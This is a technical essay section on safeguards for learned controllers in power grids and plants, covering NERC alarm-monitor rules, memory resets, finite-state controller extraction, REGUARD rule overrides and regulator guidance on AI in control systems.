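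### NERC's rules for grid control rooms

NERC's *TOP-010-1(i)* requires many grid operators to have a monitor that notifies control room staff when the alarm processor fails. NERC has a matching rule for reliability coordinators, the role MISO had in 2003. FERC, the US federal energy regulator, says these rules are meant to make operators aware when important alarm tools aren't working as intended.

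NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) explains that the monitor can be part of the same computer system as the alarm processor. NERC removed the word "independent" from a draft, but the two must not fail together. When FirstEnergy's system switched to its backup server, it copied the stalled alarm program, and it could have copied a stalled monitor in the same way. A separate device would avoid that particular failure.

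Grid operators must also set criteria for judging the quality of their data and flag doubtful data for staff, for instance with colour codes. NERC lists measurements that haven't been updated within a set time as one possible criterion, but doesn't specify the time. Similar requirements for the quality of network analysis could have drawn attention to MISO's failed calculations. These rules cover what staff see, so an automatic controller could still act on a value marked as old on the screen.

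### Resetting and recording a learned memory

With a learned controller, the simplest precaution is to clear its hidden state every *R* minutes, so that no stale state lasts longer than that. The reset also erases useful memories. If a valid memory has to last *D* minutes and *D* is shorter than *R*, the chance that a reset interrupts it is:

$$P(\text{interrupted}) = \frac{D}{R}$$

If a controller is reset every hour, a memory that has to last ten minutes has a one-in-six chance of being interrupted. In the robot experiment described earlier, fixed resets during a task made failures much more common. A plant that used two learned controllers as redundant trains would also have to reset them at different times so that they didn't both lose their memory at once.

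Recording the hidden state preserves evidence that a restart would erase, but it doesn't alert anyone when the state is outdated. The pump controller's memory unit is high during a real grid failure and stays high after the grid recovers, so an engineer couldn't tell from that value alone whether it was out of date.

A replay would be more informative. Engineers could give one copy of the controller the recorded memory and another a fresh one, then feed both the same recent readings. If only the copy with the old memory held back the pumps, that memory would be the cause. Wang and colleagues made a similar swap with their dark-room agents. A plant could run this comparison continuously, but the copies would also disagree when the old memory was correct and useful, so operators would need other evidence to decide which to trust.

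### Searching for memory states with no exit

An engineer can search a relay diagram for latches that never clear, but cannot search a neural network's weights in the same way. In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) train a recurrent controller and then fit a *finite-state controller* to its behaviour, which may make such a search possible. This simpler controller has a few memory states, called nodes, and a table that gives the probabilities of each action and next node for every observation.

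Let η(*n′* | *n*, *z*) be the probability of moving from node *n* to node *n′* after observation *z*. A group of nodes *C* has no exit if:

$$\eta(n' \mid n, z) = 0 \quad\text{for every } n \in C,\; n' \notin C \text{ and } z$$

One of the tasks has about 3,700 possible observations, so a controller with three nodes has about 11,100 combinations of node and observation to check. A computer could check them all almost instantly.

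The search would also have to include the plant, because a node's only exit may depend on a reading that never arrives, as in the earlier closed-valve example. Hudák and colleagues already combine the extracted controller with a model of its environment to calculate its performance, but they report no search for states with no exit.

The extracted controllers usually performed almost as well as the original networks. In one simulated drone task, the network succeeded 61% of the time and the extracted controller 58%. The gap was sometimes larger when one controller had to handle many versions of an environment. In one such task, the gap grew as the network improved, and further tests traced it to the limited number of nodes.

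The fitted controller imitates the network only on a sample of runs. If none of those runs includes recovery from a fault, the search could miss a latch in the original network. Engineers could avoid this by running the plant with the fitted controller instead of the network, so that they search the controller in use. They would still need an accurate model of the plant with a manageable number of states and observations.

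### Overriding a learned controller with simple rules

Engineers can also leave the network as it is and correct its actions when they appear wrong. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, tested a system called REGUARD that does this. It searches for sequences of conditions in which a learned controller does much worse than the best of several reference methods. For a sequence *e*, with *J* for performance, the difference is:

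$$R(e) = J_{\text{reference}}(e) - J_{\text{learned}}(e)$$

During a complete network outage, every method does badly, so there is little difference between them. A large difference means the learned controller made avoidable mistakes. REGUARD turns these mistakes into rules that adjust or restrict the controller's actions when certain readings occur.

The researchers tested three controllers in simulation or emulation and found conditions in which each lost 43% to 64% of the performance that was achievable. The first set of rules removed most of this gap:

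| Controller | Task | Gap removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | Choosing video quality | 85.0% |
| Sage | Setting the rate at which data is sent | 80.0% |
| Park | Assigning jobs to servers | 79.1% |

The rules also slightly improved performance in normal conditions, while retraining often worsened it. After three rounds of searching and adding rules, the average gap the search found for Sage fell from 63.8% to 3.8%. Park's improvement is less certain because the paper gives its starting gap as both 43.5% and 33.5%.

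One of Sage's faults was that it reduced its sending rate too sharply when bandwidth fell and was then too slow to raise it again. This resembles a protective action held too long, but the researchers did not trace it to a stale hidden state.

REGUARD's rules use only the current readings. A rule for the pump controller could allow the pumps to start whenever the voltage is normal and the plant needs them. It couldn't distinguish a stable grid from one that had failed three times in the last minute unless the readings included that history. Hè and colleagues argue that the inputs to such controllers already summarise recent events. But if the voltage reading froze, both the rule and the controller would be wrong.

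The search could be useful even without the rules, because it covers whole sequences of events. Engineers could use it to look for a brief fault, a recovery and a later emergency that together cause a failure. They would need a realistic simulator and a good conventional controller for comparison. Even if the search found nothing, such a sequence could still exist.

### Official guidance on AI in control systems

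The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators published a joint paper on AI in September 2024, which they say is neither a set of requirements nor guidance (CNSC, ONR and NRC, 2024). Nuclear Engineering International's *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines* reports that the paper covers how to manage AI according to the consequences of failure and the system's autonomy. A briefing from the World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS, 2024) also lists the use of existing safety engineering principles among its topics. If safeguards depend on consequences and autonomy, a controller that could block emergency pumps would need stronger ones than a controller that only advises operators.

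CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is a guide for owners of critical infrastructure, written by nine agencies from seven countries. It warns that AI can be hard to diagnose, generate false alarms and leave operators out of practice at manual control. It also covers *model drift*, in which a model becomes less accurate because new data differs from its training data. A controller affected by drift may need retraining, while one with a stale hidden state may need only a reset.

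ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, covers the use of AI within safety functions and the use of conventional safety functions to protect AI-controlled equipment, as at Yokkaichi. It is a technical report, so it provides information for engineers but sets no requirements.

### Tested safeguards and recommendations

The evidence for these safeguards varies widely. The experiments on learned controllers did not test whether a safeguard could clear a stale hidden state before a second emergency.

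| Safeguard | Current evidence or status |
|---|---|
| Age limits for grid data | NERC gives them as an example, and operators set the limits |
| Alarm-processor monitors | NERC requires them |
| Independent watchdogs in nuclear digital systems | The NRC may accept them if the applicant justifies their use |
| Reducing false safety injections | Unneeded injections fell after Babcock & Wilcox operators changed their practice |
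| Periodic memory resets | A simulated robot performed worse with fixed resets during tasks |
| Hidden-state logs and replay | Proposed here for plants; the dark-room experiment used a similar memory swap |
| Finite-state extraction | Tested on simulated tasks, without a reported search for states with no exit |
| REGUARD's rules | Tested on three network controllers in simulation or emulation |
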